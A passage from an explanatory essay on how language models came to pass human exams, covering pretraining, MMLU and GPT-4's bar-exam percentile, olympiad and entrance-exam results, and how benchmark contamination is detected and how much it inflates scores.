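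Aristo's mistakes suggest what it lacked. The developers examined 30 randomly chosen mistakes by its stronger language-model solver. In 17 cases, the search had found nothing to support the right answer. One question asked how an eagle differs from a pelican, and no sentence in the collection compared the two. Another 8 depended on information given only in the question, which no collection of science facts could supply. One described a student who grows fungus with equal amounts of agar and light but different amounts of garlic, and asked for the independent variable. Aristo chose the amount of growth instead of the amount of garlic.

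The developers also tried Aristo on simple counting problems. In one, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and gets the milk, and the question is how many objects he is holding. Aristo got 6 percent of these right, worse than guessing, because it often chose "three", which was rarely the answer. After the developers trained it on problems of this kind, it answered them almost perfectly.

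## How did general language models come to pass exams they were not built for?

The first general language models to pass exams corresponded to only one of Aristo's components, its language model. They had no search engine or store of short facts, and nobody had trained them for a particular exam. After learning to predict text, they could pass exams in law, biology and calculus.

### How predicting text produces answers

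A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or part of one. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large corpus and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token becomes more probable. They are reducing the average loss

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

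where N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gave it.

The formula has no term for exams, but the corpus contains textbooks, worked solutions and past papers. Suppose a solution to the accelerating car problem has reached "a = (25 − 12) / 6 =". A model that can do the division will put most of its probability on 2.17, so it will have a lower loss on that page than a model that has learned only the style of physics solutions and spreads its probability over many numbers. Training favours anything that makes the next token easier to predict, whether it is a memorised fact or a way of doing arithmetic.

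Larger models do better because prediction is a form of compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, a computer can use the model to store that text in about −log₂ p bits, so a lower loss means a shorter file. A small model has room for the most common patterns of language, which save the most bits. A larger one can also store facts that help only occasionally, such as whether a trespasser can recover damages for an injury, and exams test many facts of this kind.

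*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a broad test of how much models pick up this way. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, and some are practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Earlier benchmarks usually came with a large set of training questions, but Hendrycks and colleagues thought models should learn more as people do, by reading. For example, fewer than 5,000 multiple-choice bar exam questions were available, too few to learn the law from, while a single American legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes.

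The researchers gave GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, each exam question as text to continue. The prompt contained a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, up to five examples with answers, the new question, and the word "Answer:". The model's choice was whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the next token.

In 2020 this barely worked. Versions of GPT-3 with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored about 25 percent, the same as guessing. The version with 175 billion scored 43.9 percent, compared with 34.5 percent for non-specialists recruited online and the 89.8 percent that the researchers estimated for experts. Some of its mistakes were close to the truth. Asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, it chose 23 with 97.5 percent confidence, but the answer is 46, in 23 pairs. It could spell out the acronym for the order of operations in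 arithmetic but did not consistently follow that order. It did better on college medicine (47.4 percent) than on elementary mathematics (29.9 percent).

Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that making models bigger would be enough, because a model ten times larger needs roughly five times more data, and people have written much less about specialised subjects than about everyday life. They also trained a small model on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases, but this raised its score on professional law only from 32.8 to 36.1 percent. Yet two and a half years later, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on the whole benchmark.

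It's hard to say how much of this came from size alone, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, data and training compute. It did disclose that the final loss had followed a curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the training compute and a, b and c are constants. OpenAI had fitted the curve to much smaller models and predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. This is good evidence that more compute lowers the loss in a regular way, but exam scores are less regular. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 all scored at chance on MMLU, so anyone extrapolating from them would have predicted no progress.

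AI companies could collect the large amounts of data that Noriko Arai's project had lacked, partly because a model that learns from any text doesn't need text about exams.

### What later training added

After pretraining, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's responses and training shifts it towards the ones they prefer. This made GPT-4 better at following instructions but hardly changed its average score on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried, which was 73.7 percent before this stage and 74.0 percent after it. The model had learned most of what it needed for those questions during pretraining. The extra stage probably mattered more for written answers, since a model without it might respond to an essay question by writing another essay question.

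Training models to reason at length made a larger difference, especially in mathematics. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it has little chance of solving a ten-step problem if the first token has to be the answer. If it writes out the steps, each result becomes part of the text it continues from. In 2023, OpenAI's multiple-choice prompts already included sample explanations, and GPT-4 wrote its own short explanation before choosing a letter. From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers trained models to write much longer reasoning, largely by rewarding attempts that ended in the right answer.

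In a University of Hong Kong study, *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, GPT-5 scored 48 on olympiad problems in "thinking" mode and 22 in automatic mode. But Alibaba's Qwen 3 rose only from 26 to 28 with thinking switched on, so writing more does not help every model equally.

### Gates's biology challenge

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates privately saw one of the first clear passes. In mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to train an AI to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, including questions it had not been specifically trained to answer. As Gates recalled in *The Age of AI has Begun* (2023), he chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking and not just repeating facts. He told OpenAI that success would be a true breakthrough, and expected it to take two or three years.

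OpenAI showed him the result that September. Its model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert marked the exam and gave it a 5, the highest grade.

Two or three years would have been a reasonable guess for a purpose-built program. Aristo had needed five years to do well in eighth-grade science. But OpenAI didn't have to build a biology program, and the goal was probably closer than Gates realised. In the company's later tests, even GPT-3.5, the older model behind the first version of ChatGPT, earned a 4.

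Gates's choice of biology also favoured GPT-4. The model correctly answered 96.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions in OpenAI's AP Biology test, but 71.7 percent in chemistry and 57.8 percent in calculus, so a calculus exam would have made a less impressive demonstration.

### Which exams fell, and when

The table below gives scores from Hendrycks and colleagues for 2020 and from OpenAI for 2023. The Olympiad results come from Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) and Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

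| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | MMLU | GPT-3: 43.9% |
| March 2023 | MMLU | GPT-3.5: 70.0%; GPT-4: 86.4% |
| March 2023 | SAT, out of 1600 | GPT-3.5: 1260; GPT-4: 1410 |
| March 2023 | AP Biology, out of 5 | GPT-3.5: 4; GPT-4: 5 |
| March 2023 | AP Chemistry, out of 5 | GPT-3.5: 2; GPT-4: 4 |
| March 2023 | AP Calculus BC, out of 5 | GPT-3.5: 1; GPT-4: 4 |
| March 2023 | AP English Literature, out of 5 | GPT-3.5: 2; GPT-4: 2 |
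| March 2023 | Uniform Bar Exam, out of 400 | GPT-3.5: 213; GPT-4: 298 |
| March 2023 | Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | GPT-3.5: 53%; GPT-4: 75% |
| March 2023 | AMC 10 (mathematics competition), out of 150 | GPT-3.5: 36; GPT-4: 30 |
| July 2024 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Google: 4 of 6 problems, silver-medal level |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad, out of 42 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI: 35 each, gold-medal level |
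| July 2026 | International Mathematical Olympiad, out of 42 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu: 42 each |

OpenAI did not train specifically for the exams it tried in 2023. It tested with past papers and practice books, and approximated the official scoring. Some of the questions had appeared in the training data, so it calculated scores with and without them and reported the lower one.

With 25 examples in its prompt, GPT-4 also scored 96.3 percent on the harder science questions on which Aristo had scored 64.3 percent in 2019. Its grade of 4 in AP Chemistry was for the whole exam, whereas the Halo teams had encoded only part of the syllabus.

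GPT-4 scored only 3.4 points below the estimated expert score on MMLU, which left little room for the test to separate the best models. Developers turned to harder tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scored 93.2 percent on it.

The medical test in the table is a study aid for practising doctors, not a licensing exam, but GPT models have passed licensing exams too. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *GPT achieves 92.9% accuracy on the National Veterinary Licensing Examination* (2026) says researchers had earlier found that GPT exceeded the pass mark on Japan's medical licensing questions once they had translated the questions into English.

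On the SAT, GPT-3.5 did better with language than with mathematics, the reverse of what MITRE had expected. It reached about the 87th percentile in reading and writing and the 70th in mathematics, both well above MITRE's goal of the 50th. The 2005 ratings assumed a program that calculates easily and struggles with language. A model trained on text has roughly the opposite strengths, at least until it learns to write out its steps. GPT-4 scored 30 points on the AMC 10, which is what a candidate would expect from guessing.

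MITRE was partly right about essays. GPT-4 could write them, but it scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on the two AP English exams or the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. Its result on the bar exam is therefore rather surprising, since half the marks come from writing.

### What the 90th percentile meant

OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, combines 200 multiple-choice questions with essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298 out of 400. Most states that use the exam require 270 to pass.

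The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Eric Martínez looked for one in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024). The people who ran the simulation had mentioned a percentile chart available online, and a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois does put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. However, most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. Martínez therefore compared the same score with other groups:

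| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows use Illinois charts. The other two are estimates, which assume that scores follow a bell curve. First-time test takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the written half to match, so the mean total μ is 287.6. Martínez then used New York's pass mark x and the share of first-timers who fall below it. If z is the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to that share, the standard deviation is

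σ = (x − μ) / z

GPT-4's score is 10.4 points above the mean, which places it at about the 62nd percentile. For the last row, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270 and ranked GPT-4 among the rest. The paper gives this result as the 48th percentile in its summary and the 45th in its results section. Its method appears to support the 45th, since a curve that puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers puts it at about the 45th percentile of those who pass.

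All four figures describe the same exam score. "90th percentile" means that GPT-4 did better than nine in ten of the people who sat the exam in February, many of whom were retaking it. The 68th percentile compares it with the more typical July sitting, though about 23 percent of July candidates nationally are also retaking the exam. The 62nd percentile is the fairest comparison with new law graduates. The last figure puts GPT-4 slightly below the middle of the people who qualify, and on the written half it did worse than about 85 percent of them.

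The written score is also less certain than the multiple-choice score. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6 percent correct, close to the original 75.7 percent. But the lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays had no official marking guide and reported no training as bar examiners. They compared its essays with successful answers from Maryland, whose exact scores were unknown. They did send samples to independent lawyers without saying who had written them, and those lawyers gave equal or higher marks. If the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on the written half.

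Prompting also affected GPT-4's score. It got 70.9 percent of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5 percent when given detailed instructions and worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time test takers.

GPT-4 still passed, with 28 points to spare, and its improvement over GPT-3.5 is still very large, from about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers to the 62nd. But Martínez's figures contradict the stronger claim that many people took from the announcement, that the model was better than most lawyers at the exam.

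### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, worth seven points each, for contestants under 20. The problems require proofs, so a program can't get far by eliminating options. Google's 2024 entry used systems built for mathematics and took two to three days to solve four problems. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of the 42 points with general language models that reasoned in ordinary mathematical prose. Five human contestants earned full marks that year.

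In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), also scored 42, as did seven of the 666 contestants. According to Japan Today, companies had to submit their answers within a time limit and received the problems only after the contestants had finished. Xiaohongshu allowed no human help and sent its model's solutions to the Olympiad's organisers for marking.

An investor, Deedy Das, gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and reported that each scored 42 points. His test is weaker evidence because he ran it himself, outside the official marking, but it suggests that the two companies did not have an ability their rivals lacked. Three years earlier, GPT-4 had scored about as well as random guessing on a contest for American high-school students.

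### National entrance exams in 2026

The Todai Robot Project stopped in 2016, still far from passing the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. LifePrompt, a Tokyo company, has since given general models the exam each year. GPT-4 failed in 2024 and o1 passed in 2025. Kyodo News reported in *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* that in 2026 GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam and 452 on the humanities exam. The highest scores among successful human applicants were 453 in science and 434 in humanities. Teachers from Kawaijuku, a large cram school, marked the written answers.

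The gain was largest in mathematics. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports a score of 120 out of 120 in science mathematics, up from 38 a year earlier. The teachers who marked both years' answers also noticed better written reasoning, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. In 2025 the model had lost marks for errors and gaps in its explanations.

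But GPT-5.2 earned only 25 percent in world history. The markers found that it had the knowledge but connected it poorly, and it sometimes exceeded the length limit. This doesn't seem to be a general limit of language models, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro earned 80 percent on the same exam. The Todai robot had done comparatively well on multiple-choice world history questions, which didn't require it to build an argument.

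A separate test gives some assurance that these scores did not come from answers posted online. Nagase, in *Latest AI Passes the Science III Level, Nearing 90 Percent* (2026), ran three models immediately after the exam on February 25 and 26. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 all scored above 80 percent in both the science and humanities papers, where about 60 percent is usually enough for admission. The exact scores should be treated with some caution, because Nagase runs cram schools and sells AI teaching materials, and its own staff marked the answers. It did report that the models had trouble reading geometric figures, and that when a history question supplied a source document, they tended to summarise it instead of explaining it in the historical terms examiners wanted. On a question that asked for a drawing, Claude worked out the formulas but could not draw the figure.

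A similar change happened between 2024 and 2025 with the gaokao, China's national entrance exam. In June 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested seven models on papers in Chinese, mathematics and English. The best scored 303 out of 420, and Liu (2024) reported in *Chat GPT-4o, Six Other AI Chatbots Flunk China's College Entrance Math Test* that all seven failed mathematics. Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* that Chinese companies disabled some AI functions during the June 2025 exam to prevent cheating.

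In June 2026, the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi tested Tencent's assistant Yuanbao on the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, and gave it 150 out of 150 in mathematics and 142 out of 150 in Chinese (*From Full Marks in Gaokao Maths to AI-Assisted Applications*). The same month, the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News tested eight models on all gaokao subjects (*Large Models Tested on All Gaokao Subjects*). Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark-X2 tied for first in the physics track with 708 out of 750. Two experienced teachers marked the written answers without knowing which model had produced them.

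The newspaper had to reconstruct the exam papers from copies circulating online, and it used another province's geography exam because it could not get Guangdong's. These compromises make small differences between models uninformative, but they can't plausibly explain scores this high. In mathematics, some models reached the right answer with methods outside the school syllabus, for which a real examiner might deduct marks. The essays earned between 53 and 57 points. The best one lost one point for its length of 1,228 characters and two more for a flat ending and an ordinary theme.

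South Korea held its College Scholastic Ability Test in November 2026, and a reporter tried the new papers on three AI services. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 28 English reading questions and all 46 mathematics questions correctly, in what it estimated was less than five minutes. The formulas in the file were garbled, so it converted the pages to images and worked from those. For two probability questions, it also wrote a short program to list every possible combination and check its answers, which a student in the exam hall could not do.

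The free version of Perplexity got 71 of the 74 right. It left two questions blank because it could not recover a chart and a graph from the file, and chose the wrong area for a triangle inside a hexagonal prism. The free version of ChatGPT answered every English question correctly but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. It marked 12 of the others as unconfirmed and got two wrong. The reporter did not standardise the settings or the tools that each service could use, so the test is weak evidence of which company has the best model.

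## Had the models already seen the questions?

GPT-4's training data contained some of the exam questions that OpenAI tested it on. A model that has memorized a question and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to solve similar questions. Researchers use the term "contamination" when test questions, answers or close copies appear in the training data, and they say that the model has "seen" those questions.

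Contamination takes several forms. In the case of the accelerating car problem, the training data might include:

- the same problem, word for word
- a paraphrase or translation, perhaps about a lorry
- the answer alone, such as a forum post by a student who remembers getting 111 metres
- dozens of near-identical problems with other numbers

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies of test questions leaves the other forms of contamination in place, along with fragments of solutions and synthetic training data. Practice on near-identical problems is the hardest form to judge. Students are allowed to practise on past papers, but if a candidate can solve only familiar types of problem, their mark overstates what they know.

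### What a leak adds to a score

Let s be the share of questions that the model has seen, a its accuracy on those, and b its accuracy on the rest. The reported score is

R = sa + (1 − s)b

Suppose a model has seen 20 percent of the questions and gets 95 percent of those right, but only 70 percent of the others. Its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75 percent. Without the leak it would presumably have scored 70 percent, so the inflation is 5 points. In general, the inflation is s(a − b), where s is the share of questions the model has seen, a is its accuracy on those, and b is its accuracy on the rest. The same leak therefore adds less to a strong model's score. If the model got 90 percent of unseen questions right, the leak would add only 1 point.

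This assumes that the seen and unseen questions are equally hard. If websites mostly copy the easier questions, a model will do better on those even if it hasn't memorized them, and the formula will overstate the inflation.

### Searching the training data

Developers can search their training data for the test questions. For each exam question, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols, picked three random stretches of 50 characters, and searched GPT-4's pretraining data for them. If any of the three matched, the question counted as seen. The check flagged 39 percent of the questions on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and none on the bar exam. OpenAI rescored the exams without the flagged questions and concluded that contamination had very little effect overall.

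Changing a single word in a question would seldom prevent this check from finding a match. In a 300-character question, a random 50-character stretch has about a 22 percent chance of overlapping a six-letter word in the middle, so all three stretches would overlap it only about 1 percent of the time. The check would miss a question paraphrased throughout. It can also give false positives, because it ignored the answers and could flag a question that had appeared without one. OpenAI did not search the data from the later training with human feedback, which it thought was so small that it was unlikely to contain any particular question.

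Developers still rely on similar methods. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, reports a search for training documents that shared any run of eight words with a benchmark. At most 0.026 percent of the documents in any part of the data matched. The developers acknowledged that the search would not find paraphrases or translations. The low rate also does not rule out a serious leak, since one document per question would be enough to leak a whole test.

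The best evidence on what such searches miss comes from Olmo 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute, published its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of that data for what they call semantic duplicates. A training item counts as one if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They found candidates with software that compares texts by meaning, then used a language model to judge each pair. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems in a harder set from the programming contest site Codeforces.

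They then ran several companies' published filters on the pairs they had found. No filter removed more than 6.5 percent. The 50-character check from the GPT-4 report caught 6.5 percent of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3 percent of the MBPP duplicates. This weakens OpenAI's reassurance about GPT-4's exam scores. If a filter misses nearly all the paraphrases, contaminated questions stay in the test, and removing the ones it catches will hardly change the score even if contamination has inflated it.

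The 76 percent figure is less reliable than it looks because, in a hand-checked sample, the judging model wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of pairs that were not duplicates. With 100 or more candidates per problem, that error rate could give almost every problem a false match. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, and they consider their figures lower bounds because the first model also missed many real duplicates. The MBPP figure is more reliable, since about 40 percent of the sampled close matches were duplicates. But one MBPP task, flattening a nested list, is an exercise that any programming course might set.

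The search also found plain copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo's reinforcement learning, although its developers had filtered for contamination. They had reported a ZebraLogic score and have since corrected the mistake.

### Questioning the model

Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. They can give the model the beginning of a question and see whether it produces the rest. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) did this with problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and also searched for them online. Both methods suggested that GPT-4 had seen about 6 percent of the problems.

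To check whether a model has already seen a multiple-choice question, a tester can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. Knowing the subject should not help much, because many wrong options are possible. But some are easy to guess. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, the missing option is probably Sydney. The test can also miss contamination, since a model may have learned the right answer without being able to recite the question.

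Another test uses the order of the questions, because a model that trained on a test file from top to bottom should give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If the model has never seen the file, the published order has only a 1 percent chance of ranking above all of 99 random shuffles. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. It also misses questions that were scattered across the web, and it can give a false positive if the questions run from easy to hard, because the model may assign that order a higher probability even without having seen the file.

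Testers can also name the benchmark in the prompt and see whether the score changes. *Notes on Applicability of GPT-4 to Document Understanding* (2024) tried this with two sets of questions about documents and images, using both the right name and a wrong one. The results were inconclusive but suggested that GPT-4 had seen both sets.

None of these methods measures how many points a model gained. For that, someone has to give it questions it can't have seen.

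### Old questions against new ones

The simplest test is to compare a model's performance on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. In March 2023 the software engineer Horace He tried GPT-4 on 20 easy Codeforces problems. It solved all 10 of those from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones. A split that large is very unlikely to be chance, and a difference in difficulty would have to be enormous to explain it. OpenAI's own tests also showed GPT-4 doing poorly on recent problems. On ten recent Codeforces contests it earned a rating of 392, below the 5th percentile of human contestants, and it solved nothing in about half of the simulated runs.

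Contest problems may be close to a worst case, because programmers post and discuss full solutions for years. The drop is much smaller on the Indian entrance exam, where GPT-4 scored 39.6 percent on earlier exam papers and 33.8 percent on the 2023 one, which came after its training cutoff. If it had seen 6 percent of the earlier questions and answered all of them correctly, its score on the rest would be (39.6 − 6) / 0.94, or 35.7 percent. Having seen those questions could then explain at most 3.9 points of the 5.8-point gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from difficulty, since *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* notes that some earlier exam papers, such as the one from 2017, were easier.

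A cutoff date is also harder to rely on once a company releases several versions of a model. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) used medical exams that Polish officials published in April 2023. One version of GPT-4 was trained on data only up to September 2021, but a newer one was trained on data up to December 2023. The answer keys were in separate compressed files and listed only question numbers and letters, so a model could hardly have matched them to the questions. Doctors who had taken the exams might still have discussed the questions online, even before publication.

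### A fresh twin of the test

A more careful method is to write a new test that matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They worked at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and its annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. The researchers discarded problems that failed their checks, then removed more until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, leaving 1,205 problems that they called GSM1k.

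Three checks suggest that GSM1k and GSM8k are about equally hard. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8k's release did about equally well on both tests.

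Some newer models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Even models with a large drop could still solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points but solved more than half of them.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models with the largest drops were the most likely to have memorised GSM8k, by measuring how much probability each model gave to the text of the test questions. That probability had a modest positive correlation with the size of the drop (0.36). One model had a large drop without giving the questions unusually high probability, perhaps because another stage of its training had leaked the reasoning behind the solutions. The Llemma models did about as well on the new test as on GSM8k,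 even though their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data, so seeing a question does not always help a model answer it.

The leading models' scores did not drop, perhaps because their developers had filtered the data better, or perhaps because the models were good enough at arithmetic not to need the leaked questions. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company was unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that model.

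A twin test cannot detect every kind of inflation, though. OpenAI deliberately included some of GSM8k's practice problems, which are separate from its test problems, in GPT-4's training data. If this made GPT-4 better at GSM8k-style problems, it would have raised the GSM1k score too, and the two scores would still match.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how large such an effect could be. They trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples each, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by rewritten puzzles from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. They used four versions of each puzzle from half of MuSR, a rate based on how often they had found duplicates of MBPP problems in Olmo's data. The models trained on the rewrites scored about 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than those trained without them.

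That is a substantial gain on questions the models had not seen in any form. But the rewrites made up 5 percent of the training examples, which seems like a lot for one benchmark, and part of Olmo's gain came from the model without rewrites getting worse during training. It is also unclear whether the models learned MuSR's format or something more general. Olmo did not improve on a second set of detective puzzles, but it scored close to chance on those, so they could hardly have revealed an improvement.

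### Why OpenAI dropped a coding benchmark

By 2026 at least one major benchmark had contaminated the leading models' training data. One such benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects. For each one, a model must change the code to pass hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

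OpenAI had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a specific function name that was not in the bug report, so they rejected correct solutions that used any other name. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the report did not describe.

These flaws lower the score of an honest programmer and favor a model that has memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the setting was introduced around version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen over the previous six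 months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. Memorization may not have caused that rise, since earlier models may have memorized some repairs too, but the rise was not reliable evidence of progress in programming.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. This is strong evidence that all three had seen part of the benchmark, though it doesn't show how many points each gained as a result. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases.

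### Two economists set an exam

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, provided a small natural experiment. In January 2023 he reported giving ChatGPT his latest midterm in labour economics. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, as the AI researcher Matthew Barnett recalled in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan then bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029, under the terms in *AI Bet!*.

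Within three months, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he first thought his blog post with the exam had got into the training data, but friends assured him that there were no new training data. GPT-4's mistakes also suggest that it wasn't reciting the published answers. One question asked whether mechanics' wages will definitely rise if the government starts licensing them without improving their work. Caplan's suggested answer was "true", because licensing reduces supply. GPT-4 answered "false", and did so again in a separate run that Barnett marked at 66.

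Caplan then tried an exam that could not have leaked, a midterm for a new course. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), he reported that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class. If a leak had produced the first A, GPT-4 should have done much worse on this exam. The experiment had only two exams and one marker, who knew that he was marking a machine's answers, and the new exam may have been easier. A few questions also asked about arguments in published work, which GPT-4 could have learned from the web, though students would have been expected to read that work too.

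In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade in AP Microeconomics. In April, Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on nine questions from his recent final exams. ChatGPT scored 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 scored 4, he reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) on his blog.

In one of Landsburg's questions, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. A buyer who likes both equally and cares about society's resources must choose between them. GPT-4 chose the pear, reasoning that competition is efficient and monopoly is not. The right answer is the apple. A competitive price equals the cost of producing one more pear, while a monopolist charges more than the cost of producing one more apple, so the apple uses fewer resources.

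Readers disputed some of the marking, including on another question in which the government gives free coffee to 100 people queuing for raspberries. Each cup costs $1, and each person values it at 75 cents. GPT-4 answered that the social cost was $25. Landsburg put it at $100, because the coffee makes queuing more attractive and people will compete for places until the benefit is gone. One reader constructed a case in which nobody else joins the queue, and Landsburg replied that people would then get up earlier. Even with full marks on this question, GPT-4 would have scored 14 out of 90.

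Contamination doesn't explain the gap between the two economists' results, since Caplan's second exam was new too. Landsburg's questions were designed to catch students who know the textbook but apply it without thinking. In March 2024, Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam* reported that another leading model got the fruit question and one about airport noise wrong, and reached the right answers only after several rounds of leading questions. That test predates models trained to reason at length, so it is a poor guide to current ones. Landsburg's questions and answers have also been online since 2023, so a high score from a newer model would raise the same suspicion of contamination as Caplan's first A.

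### How much contamination can explain

GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Suppose GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3 on questions that weren't in its training data, and got 95 percent of the rest right. To reach its score, 83 percent of the test would have had to be in its training data. The benchmark alone can't rule this out, because the questions came from free websites.

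Exams written after a model was trained are much better evidence, because copies of the questions cannot be in its training data. Models still do well on such exams, including the 2026 University of Tokyo and Korean entrance exams and the Olympiads. Law professors at the University of Maryland found the same when they tested OpenAI's o3 on their spring 2025 finals. It earned grades from A+ to B on the same curve as the students, according to *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (Blair-Stanek and Tobin, 2026).

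Practice on similar questions could still raise these scores, since examiners tend to reuse types of problem. Rewritten puzzles added 11 points in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment. If we subtract that much as a rough allowance, GPT-5.2's score on Tokyo's science exam falls from 91 to about 80 percent, still well above the usual standard for admission. Contamination probably explains only a small part of the rise from failing exams to passing them. It is a much bigger problem when comparing models on public benchmarks, where a five-point lead could come entirely from what one model had seen in training.

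## Were the models using shortcuts?

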